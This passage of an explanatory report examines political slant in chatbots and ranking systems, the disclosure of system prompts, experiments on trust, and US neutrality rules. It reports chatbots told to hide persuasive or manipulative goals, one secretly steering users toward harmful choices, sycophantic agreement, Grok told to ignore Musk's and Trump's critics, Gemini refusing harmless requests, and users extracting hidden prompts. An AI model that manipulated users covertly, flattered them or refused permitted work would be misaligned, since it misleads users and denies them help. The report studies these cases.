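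The Times's counts give the direction of each change but not its size, so an answer that moved slightly right counts as much as one that reversed its position. An answer can also move right and remain left of centre.

### Gemini's images, February 2024

Many American conservatives saw the opposite bias in Google's chatbot, Gemini. In February 2024, its image generator produced female popes and black Nazi soldiers when users asked for pictures of historical figures.

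Google has never published the instructions behind these pictures. Users circulated a text, apparently from Gemini itself, with instructions to add different genders and ethnicities to requests for images of people, but Google didn't confirm the wording. The public learned of the problem from the images. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

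Google's account shows that the company deliberately steered Gemini towards variety in the people it depicted, but not how much of the steering came from hidden instructions rather than training, or whether anyone at Google wanted inaccurate pictures of Nazis. Most measures of political slant don't suit these images well, because a picture of a black Nazi soldier doesn't help either party. Conservatives objected to what the pictures seemed to reveal about the company's values.

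Google and xAI both disliked something their models did by default and corrected it with guidance so broad that it also affected requests they hadn't thought about. Lee thinks the cases differ because Google can solve its problem with better and more diverse data, while keeping Grok "non-woke" means restricting or spinning the information it has. Better data might make Gemini's pictures of lawyers more varied, but Google would still have to decide how varied they should be. Lee has a stronger point about facts, since making a chatbot express doubt about well-established ones does more damage than asking for variety in pictures of imaginary lawyers.

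### Twitter's ranking code, March 2023

On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code for its recommendation algorithm, as Musk had promised. Readers quickly found that the code had separate labels for posts by Musk ("author_is_elon"), Democrats, Republicans and heavy users.

Twitter's published code used the labels only to collect statistics, and nobody has shown that they changed any post's score. Twitter's engineers said they used them to check whether a change to the algorithm affected one group more than another. But the labels looked like evidence that Twitter ranked posts by party or favored its owner, Elon Musk. The suspicion about Musk was reasonable, because journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton had reported in February that Twitter's engineers had boosted his posts by a factor of 1,000. Musk said he hadn't known about the labels and that they shouldn't be there, and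 Twitter deleted them the same day.

The engineers' explanation is plausible, but the labels could still have affected ranking. If engineers dropped an update because a test showed that it halved the views of Musk's posts, the label would have influenced the feed without being part of the ranking formula. The party labels could have had a similar effect by helping Twitter notice an update that favoured Republicans. Deleting them removed something embarrassing from the code, but may also have made a partisan tilt harder for Twitter to detect.

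Ranking code is harder to interpret than a system prompt. Most people can understand an instruction to ignore Musk's critics, but to understand "author_is_democrat" they have to find out what the rest of the software does with it. They may not be able to, because platforms often leave out important parts, as Bekavac and Mayer found with X's 2025 code.

### Political cases in 2026

The system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quoted in August 2026, includes an instruction about a political dispute involving Claude's developer, Anthropic. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The prompt instructs Claude to confirm these events if someone asks, and otherwise to treat the controls like any other political topic, with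 "a fair, accurate account" and no personal opinions.

Anthropic published this prompt itself. The instruction's obvious purpose is to keep Claude from denying events that happened after its training data ends. The wording is fairly even-handed, but Anthropic was a party to the dispute, and the prompt links only to Anthropic's own statement. The prompt does include an instruction to look for newer information when Claude can search the web, which should bring in other accounts. Nobody appears to have tested whether Claude describes this dispute differently from similar ones involving other companies.

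xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written and maintained by an LLM, in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that the system had stopped reviewing edits months earlier without any announcement. The case is similar to those involving hidden instructions in that outsiders had to discover the change from the product's behaviour, though DiResta and Robertson didn't uncover a hidden instruction.

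### Leaks, forced disclosure and publication

A leak makes a text public without the company's consent, and the leaked text may be inaccurate. In a forced disclosure, a law, court or regulator requires the company to hand the text over. In voluntary publication, the company chooses what to release and when, so the text may be incomplete.

| Text | How it became public | Does the public have reliable wording? |
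|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Users read a prompt that xAI hadn't hidden | Yes, xAI confirmed the change |
| Grok, May 2025 | Users noticed strange answers | No, xAI described the change only in general terms |
| Grok, 6 July 2025 | Voluntary publication | Yes |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | xAI quoted them in its apology | In part |
| Grok's personas, August 2025 | Leak through Grok's website | Probably, given the source |
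| Gemini's images, February 2024 | Users circulated a possible text | No |
| Twitter's ranking code, March 2023 | Voluntary publication | Yes, for the parts released |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Voluntary publication | Yes |

No legal order forced any of these disclosures. The closest case was xAI's promise to publish its prompts, which followed a scandal. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on their model, but the report goes to the regulator, not to the public.

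Leaks can also reveal documents that developers use in training. In 2025 a user extracted a text of about 14,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) from Claude Opus 4.5. The text described the character and values Anthropic wanted the model to have, and Anthropic confirmed it was authentic. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, a long statement of the same kind. Such a document may reveal more about a chatbot's values than its system prompt does, because it shapes the model before any operator adds instructions.

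Few companies publish their chatbots' system prompts. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that only Anthropic and xAI published theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not. The institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) had found the same in November 2025 for the eight of these companies it covered.

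Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps earlier versions online. The published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools, such as web search. A search tool's description could matter politically if it included instructions on which sources to prefer.

xAI's record is harder to assess. The Future of Life Institute describes it as publishing Grok's prompts regularly, yet also reports that xAI had last updated its repository in December 2025. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company that publishes the prompts for its chat products. Both descriptions make some sense, because xAI's older prompts were still online, but a repository that nobody had updated for about five months was a poor guide to what Grok was following by then.

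OpenAI and Mistral keep their chatbots' prompts private but publish the prompts for their coding tools. OpenAI also publishes its Model Spec, a document of about 28,000 words that describes how it intends its models to behave, including on contested topics. The Model Spec doesn't show what ChatGPT's prompt contains on a given day.

Hidden instructions may affect tests that appear to have none. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's programming interface without supplying a system prompt. It answered correctly, so OpenAI must have been adding text of its own. Another user extracted what seemed to be the rest of that text, including a setting for answer length. Willison couldn't confirm the wording, but such a setting could affect an audit of political slant, since GPT-5.5 gave more one-sided answers when the Washington Post limited their length.

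## Whether seeing the instructions changes trust

Nobody appears to have shown Democrats and Republicans a chatbot's system prompt, real or invented, and compared how their trust changed. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared the parties, but their participants read an accusation about ChatGPT, not its instructions. Other researchers have shown people instructions without reporting results by party, or have studied different kinds of disclosure. In these experiments, disclosure usually lowered trust when it revealed something people objected to, and raised it only in narrower circumstances.

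### People who read a chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closest to a direct test. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot instructed to persuade them without admitting that goal. One group saw no notice, and a second saw a label saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the label, the chatbot's goal, and the wording of its main instructions, including the order to hide the goal.

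The AI label alone made no measurable difference, probably because 98% of people who saw no label also realised they were talking to an AI. But compared with people who saw only the label, those who read the instructions rated the chatbot 5.0 points colder on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 7.8) and 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. They also found the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Warmth isn't quite the same as trust, but since the chatbot seemed both colder and more manipulative, trust probably fell too.

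This was about as damaging a text as a company could disclose, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to an ordinary prompt. The researchers also made the text very easy to understand. A highlighted box explained that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion, and the quoted text was only a paragraph long. The nine Anthropic prompts collected in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) averaged about 11,700 characters, and a reader would have to find the political lines in the rest. Even with the short version, only 79% of the British participants later recalled seeing the chatbot's intent.

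Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recorded which party each participant supported, and 27 of their policies leaned Conservative while 23 leaned Labour, but they didn't report whether people reacted more strongly when the chatbot was told to argue for the other side. They found no clear evidence that people's initial support for the policy changed the effect of the instructions on anger or counterarguing. Their data are public, so someone could run the comparison by party, but the groups would be small. About 94 Conservatives read the instructions, and only around 36 of them would have discussed a Labour-leaning policy.

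People generally say they want to see system prompts. Neumann and colleagues showed 109 people extracts from real prompts, including some by Anthropic and xAI, and 89% wanted at least some transparency, though for some it depended on the situation. Trust was among their most common reasons. The risk that most concerned participants was that system prompts could build in a biased worldview. However, 40% also agreed that publishing prompts could let people weaponise them politically.

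The survey didn't measure trust before and after people read the extracts, or record which party they supported. Its results are compatible with those of the British experiment, because someone can want to read a prompt to decide whether to trust the chatbot, and then decide not to trust it.

### Trust in one chatbot and trust in AI

A damaging disclosure could affect only the chatbot concerned, or it could make people trust all chatbots less. The evidence on this is mixed.

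In the second of their two experiments, Orchinik and Rand told some participants which side the chatbot had instructions to argue for. Adding this to a general warning about manipulation made little difference. Opinions moved 3.2 points less with the general warning alone than with no warning, and 3.5 points less when participants also learned the chatbot's side. Across both experiments, trust in generative AI fell by an estimated 0.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval for the change −2.4 to +0.7). People apparently became more careful in that conversation without changing their minds about the technology.

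Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a wider loss of trust. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on everyday subjects such as managing money. The chatbot was secretly steering them towards a harmful choice. For about half of them, the chat window began flagging the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives after the third reply. These participants' beliefs moved 3.3 points in the chatbot's direction, against 15.3 for the other participants, and their trust in its good intentions was 0.84 SD lower.

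The researchers then told both groups what the chatbot had been trying to do. Both rated its advice lower than before, but people who had only just found out still rated it higher than people who had seen the flags during the conversation. If this also applies to political instructions, users who learn about them from a leak months later may still believe some of what the chatbot told them. General trust in AI also fell in both groups. Everyone received manipulative advice and later learned about it, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused that fall.

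A loss of trust also doesn't guarantee that people will resist a chatbot's influence. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in its morals by 0.18 SD and in its competence by 0.11 SD, but had no detectable effect on how far they thought they were in the right. The researchers conclude that labels may give a false sense of protection. However, the effects on trust and on feeling in the right may have been similar in size. The estimated reduction in feeling in the right was 0.08 SD, and the data allow for one of up to 0.19 SD, slightly more than the fall in trust in the chatbot's morals.

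### When an explanation helped

Many disclosures explain how a system reaches its decisions rather than reveal a hidden motive, and these explanations can sometimes restore the trust of people who are unhappy with the result.

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested this with 103 learners in an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted each grade for how harsh and accurate the graders were. One group saw only their final grade. A second group also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw the explanation plus the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Kizilcec then combined each learner's answers to questions about fairness, accuracy and trust into a score from 0 to 6.

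| What learners saw | Trust, grade lower than expected | Trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The explanation closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners, and the additional data reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that the original grades either confused people or turned their attention back to the disappointing result. People usually conclude from this experiment that a moderate amount of transparency works best.

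That lesson rests on only 30 to 39 learners per condition, whom Kizilcec then divided by whether they were disappointed. The explanation also closed the gap between the two groups partly because satisfied learners who read it had lower trust than those who didn't (3.70 against 4.18). Kizilcec treats the differences among satisfied learners as chance, which may be right, but the 0.70-point rise among disappointed learners isn't much larger.

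A Republican who thinks ChatGPT's answer on gun control was unfair resembles a learner in Kizilcec's study who got a disappointing grade, and an explanation of how the company aims for balance might help. But the learners had little reason to doubt the explanation they read of how bias was removed, while someone who already suspects a company of partisanship may not believe its account of its own procedure.

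Explanations of product recommendations have had mixed effects in other experiments. In Kizilcec's review of earlier work, one type of explanation made people more likely to accept a recommendation without making them trust the system more. The evidence on news feeds is thinner. Kizilcec cites a study of Facebook in which learning about the ranking algorithm didn't necessarily make users more satisfied, though it could make them more engaged. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *This is Transparency to Me* (2022) examined what users want from reports on recommendation algorithms, not whether reading one changes their trust.

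In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss experiment with 205 people, greater transparency about a civic AI project raised the share willing to donate their data by only 0.2 percentage points. But about 92% were willing even with low transparency, which left little room for an increase, so this isn't good evidence of what would happen among people who start out suspicious.

### Publishing a text or having it exposed

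A company worried about its system prompt can publish it or keep it secret and risk someone extracting it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, studied a similar choice for individuals, whether to disclose that they used AI. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors, people had less trust in someone who admitted using AI for a task. They trusted the person least when someone else exposed the AI use.

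Trust seems to have fallen mainly because people expected human effort and considered the use of AI less legitimate. The journal version, *The transparency dilemma*, reports that trust fell regardless of how the person framed the disclosure or whether it was voluntary or mandatory.

By analogy, a chatbot company would lose some trust by publishing an embarrassing instruction and more if the instruction leaked. This seems plausible, but the comparison is loose. Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person who used AI, not in the AI, and their participants learned that the person had done something they considered less legitimate. Almost every chatbot has a system prompt, so people who know this shouldn't be bothered that one exists. Their reaction should depend on what the prompt contains, and a leaked prompt that turned out to be fair might even help the company.

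### Why usage figures after the Grok incidents are hard to read

Real users' behaviour would be better evidence than survey answers. But it would be difficult to attribute a rise or fall in Grok's usage or downloads to its instructions, even though their exposure in 2025 looks like a natural experiment.

July 2025 is the clearest example, because xAI released Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts. Someone who stopped using Grok that week was probably reacting to the posts, which millions could see, rather than to the instructions on GitHub. Someone who downloaded it may have wanted the new model or been curious after reading the news. Grok is also built into X, so its usage partly depends on how many people use X.

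The February 2025 instruction about Musk's and Trump's critics is a somewhat clearer test of whether seeing the instructions changes trust, because the news was about the text itself. But xAI removed it too quickly for much of an effect to build up.

A better approach would be to compare the change among Democrats with the change among Republicans, since a new model or a burst of publicity should affect both to some extent. This wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because the parties may have reacted differently to the posts. It would also require a large survey that followed the same Grok users over time. If the survey had 100 users from each party and about a fifth of them quit, the difference between the parties' quitting rates would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

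Another problem with polls on trust in AI is that a simple before-and-after comparison could also reflect the partisan shift that followed the change of president.

### How much a text should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, helps explain why two people can read the same prompt and still disagree. Suppose each of them has some degree of belief that a chatbot is slanted against them. Expressed as odds, the rule is

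odds after reading = odds before reading × (probability of the text if slanted / probability of the text if not slanted)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose one user thinks there is a 30% chance that the chatbot is slanted, and another thinks there is a 70% chance. Both read an instruction that is four times as likely to appear if the chatbot is slanted as if it isn't. The first user's odds rise from 0.43 (30/70) to 1.71, a probability of 63%. The second user's odds rise from 2.33 to 9.33, a probability of 90%.

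| Text (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio | User who starts at 30% | User who starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging instruction | 4 | 63% | 90% |
| Instruction to be neutral, taken as sincere | 0.5 | 18% | 54% |
| Instruction to be neutral, taken as being for show | 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Damaging instruction, then a sincere neutral one | 2 | 46% | 82% |

The more suspicious user still thinks the chatbot is probably slanted after reading a sincere instruction to be neutral. A user can reach this conclusion without being stubborn or reasoning badly, because the evidence is too weak to outweigh the initial suspicion. A second, independent piece of evidence, equally strong, would be needed to lower this user's estimate of the probability of slant to 37%.

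A user who thinks an instruction to be neutral is for show won't change their mind after reading it. If slanted and unslanted companies would both write that instruction, it can't help the user tell them apart. This is especially likely with published prompts, because a company that knows the public will read its prompt has a reason to make it sound fair. A leaked instruction to be neutral should be more convincing, as long as the company didn't expect the leak.

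The last row assumes that the company replaces a damaging instruction after someone discovers it, and that readers treat the two texts as separate pieces of evidence. Both users end up more suspicious than they started. In practice, the correction might help even less, because a company caught this way has an obvious reason to publish a better instruction.

Democrats and Republicans may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. A Democrat might think Grok's instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased is four times as likely to appear in a chatbot slanted against Democrats as in one that isn't. A Republican might see the instruction as a correction and think it half as likely to appear in a chatbot slanted against Republicans as in one that isn't. If each started out 50% sure that Grok was slanted against their own party, the Democrat would move to 80% and the Republican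 to 33%. Publishing the text would then make their beliefs diverge even if both reasoned correctly from their own assumptions.

All these ratios are invented, real people may not update so neatly, and trust depends on more than beliefs about slant.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would vary both the political direction of a prompt and how it became public, then compare how Democrats and Republicans react. All participants would first read the same answers from an invented chatbot and estimate the chance that it is slanted against their party. Because the answers would be identical, any difference in trust would have to come from the prompt.

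The researchers would then randomly show participants one of three instructions: to favour Democratic positions, to favour Republican ones, or to stay neutral. Half would read that the company had published the text, and the other half that a user had extracted it and the company had confirmed it was genuine. Without that confirmation, people might distrust the leaked version because it could be fake. A further group would see no instructions.

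Afterwards, participants would estimate the chance of slant again and rate their trust in the chatbot, the company and AI in general. Dividing each person's final odds of slant by their initial odds would give the likelihood ratio they had implicitly used. If neutral instructions barely changed the odds when published (a ratio near 1) but halved them when leaked (a ratio near 0.5), participants would be treating published prompts as largely for show. Participants should also choose between this chatbot and another for a later task with a small cash prize for accuracy, since people may say they distrust a chatbot and use it anyway.

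The three texts, two origins and two parties make 12 groups, and a no-text group for each party brings the total to 14. The British experiment found an effect on warmth of about 0.2 SD. The researchers would need about 390 people per group, or roughly 5,500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between any two groups. Testing whether a leak widens the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.2 SD would take about twice as many people per group.

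## Government rules on political neutrality in AI

The US government has tried to make AI more politically neutral in two ways. Since 2025 it has set conditions on the AI models that federal agencies buy. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed treating some hidden steering of chatbots' answers as deception. The purchasing conditions are fairly secure legally but cover little of the AI that the public uses. The FTC's proposal would apply to ordinary chatbots, and civil liberties groups and free-market groups have both objected to it.

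### The executive order of July 2025

President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It instructs agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and expresses uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means a model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

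The order binds executive and military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations, with possible exceptions for national security systems. It reaches AI companies only through their contracts. If a vendor breaks the neutrality terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The order doesn't apply to the public versions of ChatGPT or Grok, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market.

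The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Read literally, the rule would let an openly conservative or liberal chatbot comply, as long as it was also truthful. xAI could make a decent case that Grok's published instruction not to defer blindly to mainstream media complies, but not if the prompt were hidden.

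The rule also includes the word "intentionally", so a developer hasn't clearly broken it if its model leans left without anyone intending it, because of the text it learned from. A model could therefore score left of centre on every test and still qualify.

The two principles can also conflict. Suppose an analyst at the Labor Department asks why employers call back some applicants less often than others. A truthful summary of the research might have to mention unconscious bias, which the order associates with DEI. A cautious vendor could train its model to leave the concept out, which would itself be a political tilt.

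### What vendors have to hand over

The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to put neutrality terms into all new LLM contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies also had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

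The memo divides disclosures into a required minimum and an optional second tier. The last column below is an assessment of how much each disclosure would reveal about political slant.

| Disclosure | Must agencies request it? | Would it reveal a political slant? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Rarely, because it mostly covers what users may do |
| Model, system or data card | Yes | Only if the developer reports a test for slant |
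| User guides and tutorials | Yes | Unlikely |
| A way for users to send feedback | Yes | One answer at a time, after the purchase |
| System prompt | No | Often, if it contains political instructions |
| Results and methods of bias tests | No | Yes, by the vendor's own definition |
| Changes made to comply with other governments' rules | No | Sometimes |

A vendor can meet the minimum with documents that large developers mostly publish anyway. The order names the system prompt first among the ways to be transparent, but the prompt is only in the optional tier.

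For agencies that want more evidence, the memo suggests tests with pairs of prompts on political topics, similar to Anthropic's. It sets no pass mark and doesn't specify the questions or the grader. The replication of the Washington Post's test showed that the same model can look slanted or balanced depending on the prompt and the choice of questions, so a vendor could report the more flattering result without saying anything false. Hickok (2026) also criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

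The memo says agencies should make the relevant contract requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But it doesn't require agencies to publish what vendors tell them, so outsiders can't easily learn whether an agency has closely examined a model for political bias or just filed the paperwork.

### The FTC's deception theory

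On the day the budget office issued its memo, Trump signed a second order telling the FTC to explain how consumer law applies when states require companies to alter truthful AI outputs. The FTC (2026) announced its response on 1 July 2026, and the Federal Register published it six days later as the proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

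The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Since the 1980s the FTC has called a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes how the proposal applies this test to AI. Companies market their systems as giving the best answers they can. Anthropic calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", for example, and xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". Consumers believe this, and according to a figure the FTC cites, more than 90% of users don't check the answers. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue another goal therefore gives them something different from what it advertised.

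The FTC's main example is a company that trains a model to "correct" what its developers see as historical injustices in the facts, while still advertising the model as accurate. Ordinary hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a model's technical limits, don't count. A company's reasons for steering the answers don't matter.

Companies can avoid liability by telling users about the other goal. *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service probably wouldn't be enough. This standard is stricter than the purchasing order, which lets vendors comply by disclosing documents. A company that published its system prompt on a rarely visited web page might satisfy a federal buyer and still deceive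 consumers in the FTC's view.

The FTC may be wrong about what consumers expect. Most Americans in AP-NORC's survey had little trust in what chatbots say about the government, so many of them evidently don't fully believe the marketing. They might still expect a company to aim for accuracy, even if they doubt that it succeeds. The evidence better supports the FTC's view that hidden slant matters to people, since readers in both parties rated answers higher in quality when they considered them unslanted.

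Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would fit the theory well, because xAI was promoting Grok as truth-seeking. Users could read the prompt by asking Grok for it, but that is hardly a prominent disclosure.

The FTC took comments until 31 July, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026. No final version appears to have followed. Even a final statement would not create new legal duties, because it would only announce how the FTC intends to apply existing law. *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), by another law firm, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The real one concerned misleading claims about what a company's conversational tool could do, a much more traditional kind of case.

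### The conflict with Colorado

The FTC's main example of a state law that could push companies into deception is Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. xAI sued in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing the law. The state repealed the original rules before the FTC published its proposal, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC thinks the new law raises many of the same concerns, because developers could still be liable for discrimination by their customers.

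Suppose a company sells a model that ranks job applicants, and the rankings favour men. The company adjusts the rankings to avoid liability in Colorado but still advertises them as the most accurate available. In the FTC's view, the company has deceived the employers who buy the model, and complying with state law is no defence. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it in this way.

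Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that the company could tell employers about the adjustment. By the FTC's own reasoning, an adequate disclosure changes what customers expect, so the company would obey both laws. One possible reply, suggested by Arnold & Porter, is that a state law can be an obstacle to federal policy without directly contradicting it, especially if the changes it encourages are hard to disclose fully. No court had ruled on the FTC's theory when the agency proposed it. Sayyed's argument seems stronger because the FTC itself offers disclosure as the solution.

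The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) also disputes the idea that an unadjusted model is the accurate one. It cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women, regardless of qualifications, because men searched for jobs more aggressively. The ACLU adds that consumers may reasonably expect an AI tool to obey the law.

This dispute has little to do with political slant as most users understand it, because Colorado's rules don't dictate what a chatbot says about issues like gun control. But Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that the FTC's theory could also apply to companies that train chatbots to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups.

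### Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's slant

Many of the objections rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms moderate posts. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but its majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show and how to arrange them, much as a newspaper editor does. The government may not override those choices to achieve a balance of views it prefers.

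Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, apply the same reasoning to chatbots. They argue that there is no original, neutral version of a model for the government to restore, because post-training always involves choosing which answers to prefer. They also imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers promise the truth and readers rely on that promise, so any paper with an undisclosed slant must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer. They say hardly anyone would regard that as simple consumer protection.

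The comparison is persuasive for deliberate choices, such as a political instruction in a system prompt, but less so for an unintended lean that a model absorbed from its training text. *Moody* also leaves the government some room to regulate. The Court didn't rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Sayyed notes that it didn't decide how the First Amendment applies to AI. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human is still making an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decision to an LLM.

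Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and not editorial judgment. On that view, a company could keep its slant as long as it didn't misrepresent it in its advertising. Part of this reply is strong, since even Sayyed, who opposes much of the proposal, agrees that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5 and that good motives don't excuse deception. The stakes for consumers can also be high. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, notes that people rely on AI for financial, legal and medical questions.

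How well the reply works depends on what the company promised. If a company advertises that its chatbot has no political instructions but instructs it in a hidden prompt to favour one party, the FTC could punish the advertisement without judging any of the chatbot's answers. But much of the marketing the FTC quotes is closer to "Meet your thinking partner", which Sayyed considers puffery, meaning praise too vague for consumers to take literally. The FTC infers an industry-wide promise from such slogans, without surveys showing that consumers understand them that way.

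The FTC would also have to decide what accuracy means for questions of value, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Sayyed would limit the policy to things investigators can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it was supposed to. That version could still cover a company that promised to weigh all sources and secretly excluded some, but it wouldn't cover a chatbot that merely emphasised one side's arguments, which is the more common kind of slant.

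Opposition to the proposal doesn't follow party lines. The free-market R Street Institute shares the FTC's worry about state laws and wants Congress to set a national framework, but its *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026) warns against "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. TechFreedom (2026), another think tank, notes that when the FTC banned certain kinds of impersonation in 2024, it left out political misrepresentations that have no bearing on a commercial transaction. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement.

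The purchasing order is much easier to defend. Even the three digital-rights groups accept that it may well be permissible, because the government can generally choose what speech to adopt through its purchases.

### Who would believe an official finding of neutrality

Official approval of a chatbot will mainly reassure people who trust the officials. In Pew's surveys, supporters of the president's party had more confidence in the government to regulate AI, though most of them still had little or none. If this pattern continues, the same certificate would appeal to different voters each time the presidency changed parties.

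Democrats also have more specific reasons for doubt. Conservatives had complained about all three examples of biased AI in the executive order, including a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Trump signed the order 15 days after Grok praised Hitler on X, but it doesn't mention that episode. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The FTC approved its proposal 2–0, after Trump had dismissed both of its Democratic members in 2025.

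Sayyed finds the same imbalance in the FTC's text. Its examples of hidden goals include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while it exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Those exemptions may be sensible, but an undisclosed safety rule also subjects users to a goal they didn't choose. Sayyed recommends applying one rule to every undisclosed goal, whatever its politics.

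The budget office's memo repeats the neutrality principle almost word for word but is more even-handed because it drops the phrase "such as DEI". However, few voters will read a procurement memo, and the order containing the original wording remains the memo's legal basis.

One way to test the order's neutrality is to reverse the parties. If a Democratic president reissued it with "such as election denial" in place of "such as DEI", and took every example from Grok, vendors would face nearly the same requirements, but many Republicans would probably see it as an attempt to control what chatbots say. The three digital-rights groups make a similar point about the FTC, warning that a future Commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science, vaccines or American history.

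A government rule could still make chatbots seem fairer by changing their answers. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, an instruction to be neutral reduced perceived slant. If vendors add a similar instruction for federal buyers and keep it in their public products, people in both parties may notice an improvement without ever hearing of the order. But a vendor could also tilt its model towards the administration's views to protect a contract. The memo's optional disclosures would probably not reveal this, because they cover changes made to comply with any government's regulations except the US federal government's.

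China's 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre when reporters asked about it. Yet American readers rated DeepSeek's answers on American political questions as close to neutral on average that year. A test that measures only tilt between Democrats and Republicans can therefore miss a government's influence. The American rules are far milder, since they ban no topic and let companies sell other models to the public.

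### European rules for feeds

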